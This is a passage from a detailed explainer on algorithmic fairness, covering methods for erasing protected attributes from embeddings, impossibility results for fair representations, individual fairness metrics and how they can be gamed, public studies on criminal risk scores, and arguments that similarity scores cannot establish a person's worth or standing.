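*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) divides an embedding's coordinates into a Fair Space, which the classifier uses, and a Sensitive Space, which it ignores. Training lowers the statistical dependence, measured by HSIC, between the Fair Space and the protected attribute and raises it for the Sensitive Space, so the Sensitive Space can hold the information about the attribute. To assign each coordinate, the method compares the coordinate's variation among people with the same label, V_y, with its variation among people in the same protected group, V_s. The coordinate joins the Fair Space if V_s/(V_y + V_s) is above 0.5. For example, if V_y = 2 and V_s = 6, the ratio is 0.75, so the classifier uses the coordinate.

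Shkabrii and colleagues compared FairSplit with the same kind of network trained without fairness terms. The gap in this table is the largest difference between groups in the share of members given the same label. Performance is the F1 score for age bands and average precision for everything else, both with a maximum of 100.

| Prediction | Protected attribute | Gap without and with FairSplit | Performance without and with FairSplit |
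|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive" face (CelebA) | Sex | 52.8; 18.3 | 84.5; 80.4 |
| High income (Adult) | Sex | 19.4; 1.0 | 76.7; 72.9 |
| Age band from a photograph (UTKFace) | Race | 27.9; 12.6 | 73.8; 70.4 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Sex and age combined | 35.2; 16.8 | 69.1; 66.8 |

The losses in performance are similar partly because of how the settings were chosen. For each dataset, Shkabrii and colleagues reported the settings with the smallest gap among those that kept at least 95% of the ordinary network's performance on validation data. The gaps also depend on the cut-off. On the income data, the gap nearly vanished at the standard cut-off but was still 19.8 points at the worst possible one, and a rival method reduced that worst-case gap to 11.0. A recruiter who interviews the top 2% of ranked applicants uses a very different cut-off from the standard one and would need to check the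 gap there.

Training FairSplit also requires labels for people's protected attributes. On the CelebA data, the gap was 28.0 points when 30% of the labels for sex were missing, and the benefit disappeared when 30% were wrong.

*KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) also uses projection, but first turns each embedding into a longer vector whose inner products approximate the Gaussian kernel. It then estimates the mean of these vectors for each protected group and projects out the directions in which the means differ. These means differ even between women at 1 and 5 and men at 3. Optional further steps project out differences in spread and other statistics.

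On short biographies labelled by profession, the largest gap between men and women in how often the system recognised a profession correctly fell from 47.3 to 41.5 points, and overall accuracy rose from 80.9% to 81.9%. On the Moji data, the corresponding gap fell from 25.6 to 16.7 points, and accuracy fell by 0.9 points. But in one test with hospital records, a regression model's error for the worst-served combination of race, sex and age rose from 5.55 to 7.01, even though its average error fell from 2.59 to 2.52. Checking race, sex and age separately would have shown only improvements.

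### Protection against one kernel and attack with another

A correction made with one kernel may fail against a classifier that uses a different one. Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, using word vectors labelled as male-biased or female-biased. Before any correction, classifiers identified the gender label with over 99% accuracy, whichever kernel they used. The correction was a game between two players, in which one chose a direction to delete from a kernel's feature space and the other trained a classifier to recover gender from what was left. A neural network then translated the result back into ordinary word vectors.

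| Kernel used for the removal | Accuracy of a classifier with the same kernel | Accuracy of a classifier with a polynomial kernel | Accuracy of a small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 98% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 98% (different settings) | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 98% | 97% |
| Laplacian | 75% | 98% | 97% |

Even changing the polynomial kernel's settings undid the protection, because each kernel has its own feature map, and deleting a direction from one leaves the signal in others. Combining several kernels didn't help. The protection carried over well only to the sigmoid kernel, and partly to the linear one.

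The correction still reduced the association between gender and field when Ravfogel and colleagues ran the Word Embedding Association Test on male and female names and the names of scientific and artistic fields. The score fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, and removing gender with the linear kernel worked as well as with the others. Agreement with human ratings of word similarity barely changed. A company that only compares these vectors by cosine similarity would therefore see less stereotyping, although anyone with a small neural network could still recover gender from them.

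Akbari and colleagues explain that kernel projection leaves so much information about the protected attribute because it stops only linear classifiers from recovering it in the kernel's feature space. A nonlinear classifier can still look for patterns there. The simplest form of KINDER has the same limit, since it equalises only the groups' averages in that space. Mogharabin and colleagues say that their guarantee covers only the statistics they choose to equalise. Akbari and colleagues propose Obliviator, which trains a network so that its output has a low HSIC with the protected attribute, rearranges the output to make the useful information easier to find, and repeats both steps many times.

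After Obliviator was applied, the best of several nonlinear classifiers recovered the removed attribute with accuracy close to chance. The best earlier methods left that accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, depending on the data. How much useful information was lost depended on the language model. When labels for the task were available, removing gender from DeepSeek's vectors for biographies only slightly reduced accuracy in predicting professions. Akbari and colleagues conclude that much of the loss comes from how a model has entangled gender with profession, and need not reflect a link between them in the world. These are the strongest results so far against nonlinear recovery, but they cover only the classifiers that the researchers tried.

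The effect of a correction also depends on the sample used to fit it. Akbari and colleagues altered a collection of posts so that 80% of the happy ones were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones in Standard American English. Removing the dialect signal then destroyed more information about mood than it did with a balanced sample. A correction fitted to unrepresentative data may rely on a pattern that holds in the sample but not in the group.

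### A new population or a new task

Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove that a correction that works perfectly on the data used to design it can still fail for other populations. Suppose the corrected representation keeps only whether a nurse has worked nights, which is true of half the men and half the women in the design data. Hiring on that fact satisfies demographic parity. At another hospital, 80% of the male applicants and 20% of the female applicants have worked nights, so the same rule and representation produce a gap of 60 percentage points between their hiring rates.

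The general proof starts with any decision rule that accepts some people and rejects others. There must be a group with somebody the rule accepts and another group with somebody it rejects. A population made up of people like these two has the largest possible gap. The only representation that is safe for every population is a useless one that gives everyone the same value.

Keeping the population fixed doesn't rescue a representation meant for many tasks. Here Lechner and colleagues use *equalised odds*, which requires the groups to have the same rate of false positives and the same rate of false negatives. They consider two tasks and assume that the groups' success rates differ on at least one of them. No representation can then allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also guarantee that every classifier using it satisfies equalised odds on both. (Tasks with exactly opposite answers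 are an exception that they overlook, since a perfect predictor of one is then always wrong about the other, equally so for both groups.)

The reason is that someone can use a predictor for the wrong task. Suppose a perfect predictor of who will finish a training course accepts 60% of men and 40% of women, because those are the shares who would finish. If an employer uses it to hire night staff, and suitability for night work is unrelated to finishing the course, it will accept 60% of the suitable men and 40% of the suitable women.

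The standard in these theorems requires a representation to be fair even for the worst possible population and, in the strictest version, even when its user is trying to discriminate. Real applicants may never be distributed so badly. But Lechner and colleagues point out that the mix of applicants changes between employers, branches and years, so a developer cannot certify an embedding once and sell it as fair for all uses.

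They also show that an attribute's effect on fairness depends on which other attributes are used with it. Suppose half the men and half the women work at the north hospital and the rest at the south one. All the men but none of the women wear blue badges at the north hospital, and the reverse is true at the south. Neither the hospital nor the badge alone reveals anyone's sex, but together they reveal it perfectly. A buyer can therefore join two files that were each safely corrected and recover the information that both corrections removed.

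### What demographic parity costs when base rates differ

Even for one task and one known population, Zhao and Gordon prove that demographic parity sets a minimum on a predictor's errors. In the census data, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women had a high income. Under demographic parity, the predictor labels the same share q of each group as high earners, so it must be wrong about at least |31.0% − q| of the men and |q − 11.3%| of the women. These error rates add up to at least 19.7% for any q, so at least one group has an error rate of 9.85% or more. If the shares labeled as high earners may differ between the groups, the minimum sum of the two error rates falls by the size of that difference.

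The actual error can be well above the bound. With ρ = 5, the two error rates must add up to at least 16.5%, but they added up to 29.5%, mostly because income is hard to predict from census answers. Shkabrii and colleagues measured the loss in performance more directly by changing only the difference in base rates. As that difference grew from 5 to 45 points, the loss in average precision from using FairSplit rose from 0.9 to 6.7.

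Whether an employer should mind this increase in error depends on how sound the labels are, because error in the bound means disagreement with the record. If past examiners marked women down, as in the experiment by Isley and colleagues, a predictor that disagrees with the record may be closer to the truth. If the labels are sound, the extra errors are real, and some of the people misjudged are qualified.

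As an alternative, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) offers *accuracy parity*, which requires the same error rate in each group. A perfect predictor meets this requirement even when base rates differ. But the kinds of error can still differ between groups. For example, a lender whose only errors are wrongly approving 10% of men and wrongly rejecting 10% of women has the same error rate for both.

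### Guarantees that survive

Lechner and colleagues describe conditions under which a representation can offer narrower guarantees. If the designer knows the population, a representation can guarantee demographic parity for every decision about that population. To guarantee equalised odds, the designer also needs the correct answers for the task. A hospital that hires for one post from a stable pool of applicants may meet both conditions, at least until the pool changes.

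*Fair Representation* (2021) addresses the impossibility results with approximate guarantees for several kinds of group fairness at once, for tasks the designer doesn't know in advance. The guarantees are exact only when base rates are equal, which is also when the conflicts between fairness measures disappear. For other tasks, a user must accept a representation that is either less fair or less informative.

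A designer can also limit which predictors people may use. Shkabrii and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between groups for classifiers that apply a linear rule to the Fair Space. The limit falls as HSIC or the number of Fair Space coordinates falls, and rises as the smallest group becomes rarer. It applies to average raw outputs, so a cut-off can still treat the groups differently, as with the women at 1 and 5. They also report that a nonlinear classifier could recover the protected attribute from the Fair Space. The guarantee is therefore more useful to a company that controls its own classifier than to one that publishes its embeddings for others to use.

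### What a correction cannot add

All these methods take the existing record as their input, so applicants A and D, whose records are identical, still get the same score when compared with anyone else, although only one of them pays rent reliably. Zhao and Gordon cite the principle from information theory that processing data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart.

Erasure can increase the error caused by a missing attribute. In the earlier example, an admissions office gave 5 points for public service, but the representation recorded only pronouns. The best predictions were 3 points for women and 2 for men, with an average squared error of 6. If an engineer erases the pronouns, everyone gets 2.5 points and the average squared error rises to 6.25. The scores no longer depend on sex, but a woman who has done public service gets half a point less than before, and a man who has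 done none gets half a point more.

Irrelevant attributes also survive, because erasure targets information linked to the protected attribute, regardless of its relevance to the job. Suppose that in the example of Mia, Olga and Noah, the axis left after projection measures only cover letter length. Before the correction, letter length accounted for 2 of the 10 units of squared distance between Olga and Noah. Afterwards it accounts for all the remaining distance, so the employer is now matching nurses entirely by how much they wrote. Similarly, FairSplit narrowed the gap between men and women in predictions of who is "attractive", but an employer that used those predictions to screen receptionists would still be choosing them by their faces.

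## Who should decide which differences between people count?

An employer that no longer wants to match nurses by the length of their cover letters still has to choose what to match them by. One well-known definition of fairness makes this choice explicit, because users of the definition must first state how different any two people are.

### Individual fairness

*Individual fairness* requires a system to treat people similarly if they are similar for the task. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues put it in mathematical form in "Fairness Through Awareness" (2012):

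D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y) for any two people x and y

M is the decision rule, which gives each person a probability of each outcome, and D is the distance between two people's probabilities. *Fairness Under Composition* (2018) notes that when there are only two outcomes, such as an interview or no interview, D is the difference between the two people's chances of getting an interview. The *fairness metric* d is the distance between the people themselves, and it should count only differences relevant to the task. Two people can be far apart as candidates for a nursing post and still be moral equals. The rule may treat two people, x and y, differently, but D cannot exceed d.

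Of the two equally skilled nurses in the earlier example, one has worked 10 years in the country's hospitals and the other has worked 6 years there and 4 abroad. Suppose a hospital's software gives the first a 90% chance of an interview and the second a 60% chance, and the hospital sets d to the gap in experience divided by 10 years.

| Experience that counts | d | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in the country's hospitals | 0.4 | 0.3 | Fair |
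| All years of nursing | 0 | 0.3 | Unfair |

The software makes the same decisions in both rows, and the inequality doesn't show which row is right. The hospital can't take d from the software it wants to check, because if d were the gap between the software's own probabilities, D would equal d for every pair and any software would pass. Past decisions are no better as a source, because a hospital that has always ignored foreign experience would end up with a metric that ignores it too. The metric has to come from outside both because, as Goodman argued, people are similar only in some respect, and somebody has to specify which one.

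Dwork and colleagues proposed using "the 'best' available approximation as agreed upon by society" as the similarity metric, according to Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*. They left the choice of metric to regulators or civil rights organisations, according to Mukherjee, Yurochkin and colleagues (2020), in *Two Simple Ways to Learn Individual Fairness Metrics from Data*. Eight years after the proposal, Mukherjee and colleagues knew of no widely accepted metric for most tasks.

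The definition is attractive despite this gap, because it catches unfairness that demographic parity misses. Suppose a university reads the majority group's applications carefully and admits the best 20%, but picks 20% of a minority group by lottery. Both groups have the same admission rate, but an outstanding minority applicant has a 20% chance of getting in, while an equally outstanding majority applicant is almost certain to. The university fails the test because d is close to 0 while D is close to 0.8.

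The definition also forbids most sharp cut-offs. Suppose everyone who scores above 0.5 gets an interview, and two applicants score 0.51 and 0.49, so the distance between them is 0.02. Their chances of an interview are 1 and 0, so D is 1, which is more than the distance. To comply, the employer would have to choose by lottery among applicants near the cut-off. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who object that a very similar formal principle would rule out a minimum driving age.

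### A metric that permits anything

If developers can choose both the attributes and the metric, the condition may rule out nothing at all. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, proves this with a construction that takes three steps:

1. Include something unique in each person's record, such as a fingerprint or an identification number.
2. Set d to 0 for identical records and 1 for different ones. No two people share a record, so d is 1 for every pair.
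3. D is at most 1, so D ≤ d for every pair, whatever the software does.

A hospital that interviews every man and no women would pass. At the other extreme, if d is 0 for every pair, the hospital must give everyone the same chance, including people with no nursing qualification.

Few developers would defend either metric in public, but Räz argues that other metrics can have the same problem to a lesser degree. The more weight a metric puts on details that distinguish individuals, the fewer decisions it rules out.

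Binns argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2019) that individual fairness does not truly treat people as individuals, because it compares them by recorded attributes and so generalises about everyone with the same record. Räz replies that a sufficiently detailed record distinguishes every individual. Both are right, but if a metric treats everyone as unique, it offers no protection, because no two people count as similar enough to require similar treatment.

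Fixing the metric does not prevent all manipulation either. Suppose everyone in group P scores 0.6, while half of group Q scores 0.4 and the other half 0.8, and these scores satisfy the condition. A developer then changes every score between 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.4, and lowers every higher score by 0.2. No two people's scores are further apart than before, so the new scores also satisfy the condition. Everyone in P now scores 0.4, while the higher-scoring half of Q scores 0.6. With a cut-off of 0.5, P's acceptance rate falls from 100% to zero, while Q's stays at 50%.

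Comparing group averages would expose this trick, because P and Q both averaged 0.6 before the change, but afterward P averages 0.4 and Q averages 0.5. Räz therefore recommends combining individual fairness with group measures. The trick works only when the groups' scores are distributed differently, and it usually harms some people the manipulator did not want to harm.

### Learning a metric from people

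Few people could write a formula for the distance d, but many can say which of two applicants is more like a third. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, builds a metric from such answers, given by an *arbiter*, a fair-minded person who knows the field and has no explicit biases. The arbiter answers easy questions ("Is Mia closer to Olga or to Noah?") and a few hard ones that require a number ("How far is Mia from Olga?").

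The method relies on the fact that individual fairness only limits how differently a system may treat people. If an estimate of d is too low, software that satisfies it also satisfies the true metric. Pick one person r as a representative and define

d_r(x, y) = |d(r, x) − d(r, y)|

By the triangle inequality, d_r is never larger than d. If Mia is 0.3 from r and Olga is 0.5 from r, they must be at least 0.2 apart.

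The arbiter's comparisons are enough to sort everyone by distance from r. For 1,000 people, this takes about 9,000 easy questions, far fewer than the 499,500 possible pairs. The arbiter then gives numerical distances for a few people along the sorted list, and the method fills in the rest.

The estimate can be far too low. If Mia and Noah are both 0.3 from r, d_r gives a distance of 0 between them, but they could actually be 0.6 apart. Software constrained by d_r must then give them equal chances even if only one of them is qualified. Ilvento reduces the problem by using several representatives and keeping the largest estimate for each pair.

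The main results also assume that the arbiter never changes their mind and that multiple arbiters all agree. A variant allows limited errors and lets the arbiter call a comparison too close to judge.

Mukherjee and colleagues assume that people agree about fairness more often than they disagree, and try to capture that agreement in a metric. Their first method, FACE, takes groups of items that should count as comparable, finds the directions in which the items within each group differ, and removes those directions from the metric. It resembles the projections used to erase a protected attribute, but it uses judgements of comparability instead of labels for sex or race. Their second method, EXPLORE, uses pairs that people have marked as comparable or not. It finds the metric that best fits these judgements, assuming that a pair at distance d is marked comparable with probability 2/(1 + eᵈ).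 This probability is 1 at distance 0 and about 0.24 at distance 2.

Both methods were tested on word vectors, with 1,200 popular baby names treated as comparable. Before the correction, the vectors showed seven unwanted associations, such as one between European American names and pleasant words. Each method, with FACE in its strongest version, made five of the seven statistically insignificant and preserved harmless associations, such as the one between flowers and pleasantness.

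One test on census records combined EXPLORE with an existing method for training fair models. The share of income predictions that stayed the same when a person's marital status changed rose from 84.8% to 96.6%, while balanced accuracy fell from 82.9% to 79.4%. Most of the improvement came from the training method, which had reached 93.4% with an earlier metric.

These tests show that the mathematics works, but the researchers did not collect judgements from the public or from anyone the predictions might affect. They decided that all names were comparable. For the census data, they treated a man and a woman as comparable if both earned over $50,000 or both earned less. That choice builds any pay discrimination into the metric. A woman who earns less than $50,000 because her employer underpays her would count as comparable to men who also earn less than that, but not to men who earn over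 $50,000 for the same job.

### What people said about criminal risk scores

Two studies asked members of the public which attributes should count in scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation* (2025), Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues showed 234 Americans with university degrees 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. The defendants in each pair had similar criminal histories, but a model had rated one as high-risk and the other as low-risk. Participants judged whether the different ratings were fair. One group saw only criminal histories, and three groups also saw the defendants' race, sex or age. At the end, all participants said which attributes a model should use.

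| Information shown | Ratings of "fair" | Participants who would let a model use this attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal history only | 54.0% | 91.5% |
| Criminal history and race | 55.9% | 6.0% |
| Criminal history and sex | 54.2% | 17.5% |
| Criminal history and age | 58.5% | 35.5% |

(In the last three rows, the final column refers to the added attribute.)

The differences in the middle column were not statistically significant, but this does not show that the attributes had no effect. The figures for age are compatible with anything from no effect to an increase of about 9 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because each person gave 14 ratings. An increase would also be hard to interpret. Nguyen and colleagues planned to treat one as a reason to leave the attribute out of the metric. But in 10 of the 14 pairs the defendants differed in race, sex and age, so an increase could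 also mean participants thought the attribute justified different ratings, which would be a reason to include it.

Participants' written explanations suggest that some did think this about age. In 62% of the 66 explanations that mentioned age, participants used it to defend the different ratings, often arguing that younger people are more likely to offend. No participant used race to defend the different ratings in the 13 explanations that mentioned it.

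Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the metric should count age and sex but ignore race. The experiment can't support this distinction, since it found no significant difference between the three. They rely instead on legal and policy arguments, the best of which is a thought experiment in which two defendants are identical except for race, and only the Black defendant gets a high-risk rating. A metric that ignores race puts them at distance 0, which shows that the rating is unfair. A metric that counts race might place them far enough apart for the different ratings to seem fair.

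The other study, Shah's *Elicited Adaptation* (2026), measured agreement among ten people who judged whether a risk score should treat pairs of defendants similarly. They judged 500 pairs of Black defendants and 500 pairs of white defendants from the COMPAS data. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.55 for the Black pairs and 0.51 for the white pairs. Ilvento's assumption that all arbiters agree is far from true here.

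Shah then asked 30 Black and 30 white respondents how large a gap they would accept between the risk scores of two similar defendants. Each respondent judged 200 pairs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical Black respondent had an even chance of accepting a gap of 0.039, and the typical white respondent a gap of 0.063. On a stricter measure, the medians were 0.035 and 0.060, and the difference was not statistically significant. Black respondents judged only Black defendants and white respondents only white ones, so even a clear difference could have come from the defendants rather than the respondents.

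Respondents disagreed more within each panel than the two panels differed from each other. On the stricter measure, the middle half of Black respondents ranged from 0.020 to 0.100, and the middle half of white respondents from 0.035 to 0.178. A single "community standard" would misrepresent many members of each group.

Satisfying everybody can require large changes to people's scores. Shah gives an example with four people who score 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Suppose one panel wants a gap of at most 1/6 between the two lowest scorers and between the two highest, and another panel wants the same limit for the middle two. A developer can satisfy either panel without moving anybody's score by more than 1/12. To satisfy both, the developer has to move some scores by 1/4, three times as far.

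A model can also easily meet a limit on score gaps without changing any decisions. Shah took a model that broke the respondents' limits for 22% of similar pairs and moved every score to a tenth of its original distance from 0.5. Scores of 0.7 and 0.4, for example, become 0.52 and 0.49. This removed all the violations, but with a cut-off of 0.5, every defendant kept the same label. A panel that wants to protect defendants therefore has to set limits on what happens to them, such as detention or release, as well as on their scores.

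### Fleisher's objections

Fleisher accepts individual fairness as one useful tool among several, but argues that it can't define fairness. A university that rejects every applicant treats similar people similarly, and so does a court that raises every defendant's risk score by the same amount for no reason. The applicants and defendants could still rightly complain that they were treated unfairly.

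Defenders can reply that individual fairness is only a constraint. A university should look for the most accurate rule that satisfies it, and rejecting everyone is very inaccurate. They can also say that the rejected applicants were wronged in a way that individual fairness doesn't cover. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025) argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that fairness notions should rest on comparisons between people, and on that view a university that rejects everyone has treated nobody worse than anybody else. But defenders who say this concede most of Fleisher's point, because a system can then satisfy individual fairness and still wrong everyone it judges.

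Ben-David and colleagues propose two further requirements that make individual fairness more useful to the people it should protect. Any failure should produce finite evidence, such as the records and outcomes of two nurses. Any failure should also have a direction of harm, which requires ranking the possible decisions from better to worse. The inequality of Dwork and colleagues lacks this direction, so it can show that the two nurses' chances are too far apart, but not that the nurse with the 60% chance has the grievance.

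Fleisher also objects that arbiters may share a bias. Averaging ten arbiters' answers removes much of the error if their mistakes are unrelated, but if all ten undervalue foreign experience, the average will too. Defenders can add a check that Ilvento proposed in 2019. They ask an arbiter whether a sensitive attribute should affect a judgement and, if the arbiter says no, show the same case to other arbiters with the attribute removed or changed. This would catch some bias about sex or race, but it would miss a prejudice that nobody thought to test for. Fleisher's remedy is to check group outcomes as well.

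Fleisher also argues that some values have no common scale. An admissions committee can't choose between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Claire then retakes a test and gains 20 points, but the committee still can't choose. If similarity is measured as distance from an ideal student, Bridget must be as far away as Claire both before and after the retest. But the retest brought Claire closer to the ideal, so no set of distances can match the committee's judgments.

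A defender could reply that the committee's indecision does not mean the distances are equal. Bridget's distance might be 0.300 while Claire's moves from 0.305 to 0.295, and both gaps might be too small for the committee to notice when comparing such different people. Fleisher would answer that the committee could reasonably stay undecided even if it knew everything about both applicants. In practice, the committee could still agree that the two are close and give them nearly equal chances. Fleisher's objection is stronger when applicants are far apart on several values, because any number for d then determines how much scientific achievement a given amount of charity work is worth.

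### Is "treat like cases alike" empty?

Fleisher's deepest objection is that people must make moral judgements before they can use the definition. Suppose one university's software prefers white applicants because racism on campus and in the job market makes them more likely to succeed. Another university's software treats a Black applicant with a test score of 1250 as similar to a white applicant with 1400, to allow for bias in the test and unequal access to preparation. Both programs satisfy the definition under a suitable metric. The definition does not tell us when race may count, so we need our own view on that to say that the first university is acting worse.

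The legal scholar Peter Westen had made the same argument about law in "The Empty Idea of Equality" (1982). By the same reasoning as Goodman's, "like cases" can only mean cases that are alike under some rule. Once a hospital has a rule that nurses with ten years' experience get an interview, telling it to treat like nurses alike adds nothing, because the rule already determines whom to interview.

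The usual reply is that the principle still requires consistency. Suppose a hospital has no rule about how much foreign experience is worth. If it gives one nurse an 80% chance of an interview and an otherwise identical colleague 70%, the colleague has a complaint, even though either figure would have been acceptable for both. The principle therefore adds a requirement where the rules leave a choice open. It also helps where the rules are clear, because an inspector with a metric can search thousands of decisions for pairs that violate the principle.

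But consistency protects people only if the hospital can't redefine "alike" after seeing the results. Otherwise, it could answer the colleague's complaint by adding a new attribute to the metric, and Räz's construction shows that one is always available.

### Experts, affected people, courts and legislatures

Whether four years of nursing abroad should count is partly a question of fact, because experts can test whether nurses trained abroad perform as well as others with the same total experience. But experts have no special authority on whether a hospital should overlook a career gap that a nurse spent caring for a child, even if the gap predicts slightly worse performance. Fleisher makes a similar point about Dwork and colleagues' suggestion that a system for diagnosing heart patients might supply a similarity metric. Such a system may identify patients with similar hearts, but it probably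 contains no judgement about which differences it is fair to count.

The people a system scores often know what their records leave out. Ilvento gives the example of a student who took a year away from school, where an arbiter may need to ask whether the reason was illness or suspension. But affected people also have interests at stake, and Shah's respondents disagreed widely even within a panel. Ilvento leaves open how to select arbiters, including whether historically disadvantaged groups should choose some of them. Learning a separate metric from each arbiter helps, because a developer can later add or remove an arbiter without starting again.

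Courts can examine pairs of people closely, and a claimant can bring the kind of finite evidence that Ben-David and colleagues require. Judges also know how records come about. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 1978 ruling that let California's juvenile courts, unlike its adult courts, rely on an accomplice's uncorroborated testimony. Two defendants who did the same thing, one at 17 and the other at 18, might therefore have different conviction records, and a metric that counts convictions but ignores age would rate them as too different. But courts usually act only after somebody complains, and their rulings restrict which metrics can be used without specifying one. American judges scrutinise official distinctions by race most strictly, by sex less strictly and by age least, but that ranking does not determine how many convictions a metric should treat as equivalent to a one-year difference in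 age.

Legislatures have the best claim to decide which differences must never count, because voters can remove legislators and the laws they pass apply to every employer or court. They can also decide that a sharp cut-off, such as a minimum driving age, is justified despite being unfair to people just below it. But a legislature can't write a metric for every job, and a majority may be content to ignore a minority's circumstances. Nguyen and colleagues found that no state or federal statute or regulation in the United States had put individual fairness into practice by 2025.

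None of these four can supply a good metric alone. For the nursing post, the legislature could reasonably exclude certain differences, nurses could propose attributes and challenge comparisons, experts could test which attributes predict good work, and courts could hear complaints. The hospital would have to publish the resulting metric before making any decisions, so that a rejected nurse could check her case against it.

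## Can a similarity score establish a person's or group's worth or standing?

A rejected nurse can check the decision against the hospital's published metric to find out whether the hospital followed its own rules. But people easily go from thinking someone is "unlike our best staff" to thinking they are "not as good", and sometimes to thinking they "count for less". That last judgment is about *worth*, a person's moral value, and *standing*, the consideration, rights or rank that a person or group is due.

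### The missing premise

The argument that a similarity score can't establish either of these has five steps:

1. A similarity score depends on a description of people and a rule for comparing descriptions, and somebody chose both.
2. Choosing to record an attribute does not show that people with more of it, or less, are worth more.
3. The score therefore shows only how alike two descriptions are under that rule.
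4. A conclusion about worth or standing needs a further premise, namely that some quality confers worth or standing and that the score measures this quality.
5. That premise contains a value judgement, which somebody has to defend on other grounds.

The reasoning follows David Hume's 1740 observation that statements about what is do not by themselves imply what ought to be. It doesn't depend on value judgements being arbitrary, or even on people having equal worth. An egalitarian and a racist could both accept all five steps and disagree about the extra premise.

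In *One Another's Equals* (2017), the philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses Hastings Rashdall's 1907 claim that the well-being of very many Chinese and Black people might have to give way so that a smaller number of white people could lead a higher life. Rashdall's argument depends on a claim about who is capable of a "higher life" and a claim that such a life counts for more. Evidence about people's abilities could refute the first claim, but no measurement of skulls, genes or test results bears on whether some people's well-being should count for more.

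A developer who chooses attributes because they seem important makes a value judgement before computing any score. If a hospital records punctuality because it values punctual nurses, a high score doesn't confirm that punctuality is valuable.

### Ranking needs a reference point

Even when the attributes are good ones, a symmetric score doesn't rank people, because x is exactly as similar to y as y is to x. If two people are at 2 and 7 on a line, the distance between them is 5 in both directions. To rank them, someone has to pick a point to measure from.

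| Reference point | Distance of the person at 2 | Distance of the person at 7 | Who ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 7 | The person at 2 |
| 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | Tie |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | The person at 7 |

If two people are ranked by how close their values are to a reference point, moving that point from 0 to 10 can reverse their order, although neither person has changed. Anyone can come first under any distance measure if they are the reference point, because their distance from themselves is zero. The same is true of groups, which is why the distances between Indian castes became a ranking only when readers measured from the Brahmins.

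A similarity score can't establish a person's worth even when the reference point is an ideal. If a hospital's ideal nurse has 10 years' experience, applicants with 6 and 14 years get the same score. If more experience is always better, the hospital should rank applicants by experience instead of similarity. If 10 years is best, the hospital needs a reason for that other than the score.

### Why typical is not better

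The population average is not a neutral reference point, since members of a minority can be far from it simply because there are few of them. Suppose a share p of the population is at 2 and everyone else is at 7. The average is 2p + 7(1 − p), so a person at 2 is 5(1 − p) away from it and a person at 7 is 5p away. If 90% of people are at 2, these distances are 0.5 and 4.5. If 90% are at 7, they are 4.5 and 0.5. The two positions are the same in both cases, so the distances change only because the group sizes do.

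Being unusual can be good or bad. If the average nurse in a hospital makes four medication errors a year, a nurse who makes none and a nurse who makes eight are equally far from that average.

Researchers who use embeddings face the same ambiguity. Durstewitz (2026), in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*, proposes a way to measure how far a group's understanding of a word departs from that of a reference population. Participants write short responses to the word, and a model turns them into embeddings. The researcher compares the distances between the group and the reference population with the distances within the reference population, which show how much ordinary people differ from one another.

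Durstewitz suggests using this method to ask whether judges differ from the public in their concept of justice, and whether people with psychopathy differ from others in their concept of remorse. The two comparisons could produce the same number, although the difference might reflect training in judges and a deficit in people with psychopathy. A researcher would need other evidence to determine the cause. If the researcher made judges the reference population, the public would be the group that deviates.

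If a model's training data includes few people like an applicant, its predictions about her are probably less reliable. That gives the employer a reason to review her case by hand, but not to mark her down.

### Can a tested score show merit?

A hospital could follow its nurses for two years and find that those whose profiles resemble the top performers' make fewer medication errors. The similarity score would then be evidence of merit, in the sense of being good at a job. The five-step argument allows this because the study provides the missing evidence, and hardly anyone disputes the value premise that hospitals should want nurses who make few errors.

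But the conclusion covers only what the hospital tested, not who would make a good teacher or whose vote should count. It is also a prediction, and the nurse has not yet done anything good by resembling good nurses. The philosopher Richard Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, separates *earned worth*, which varies with how people act, from *unearned worth*, which people have simply as persons. A record of careful nursing may add to someone's earned worth without making her unearned worth any greater than her patients'.

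Waldron makes a similar distinction about standing. A *condition status* depends on a person's situation, such as being bankrupt or under age. A *sortal status* depends on what sort of person they supposedly are, as when the law divided people into slaves and free citizens. A well-tested score can support a limited decision about someone's situation, such as whether she gets this nursing post. Treating her as a lower sort of person requires a claim that the hospital's study did not test.

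An accurate test of merit can still be part of an unfair system. In "The Idea of Equality" (1962), Bernard Williams imagines a society that gives great prestige to its warriors, who need to be very strong and used to come only from wealthy families. Reformers let everyone compete in a test of strength, but the rich still win nearly every place because the poor are undernourished. The test correctly predicts who will fight well, but it doesn't show that the losers had a fair chance, let alone that they matter less.

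### If standing depends on capacities

Some theories link moral standing to measurable qualities. According to *A Critique of Contemporary Egalitarianism*, Aristotle made reason the criterion of worth and thought that some people were slaves by nature. Many modern philosophers also appeal to rational capacities to explain why humans have higher moral status than rats. If such capacities matter, similarity to a highly rational person might seem to matter too.

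This appeal to capacities creates a difficulty that Arneson calls the "Singer Problem", after the philosopher Peter Singer. Rational capacities vary among humans as well as between species, so ranking humans above other animals by their reasoning seems to imply ranking some humans above others.

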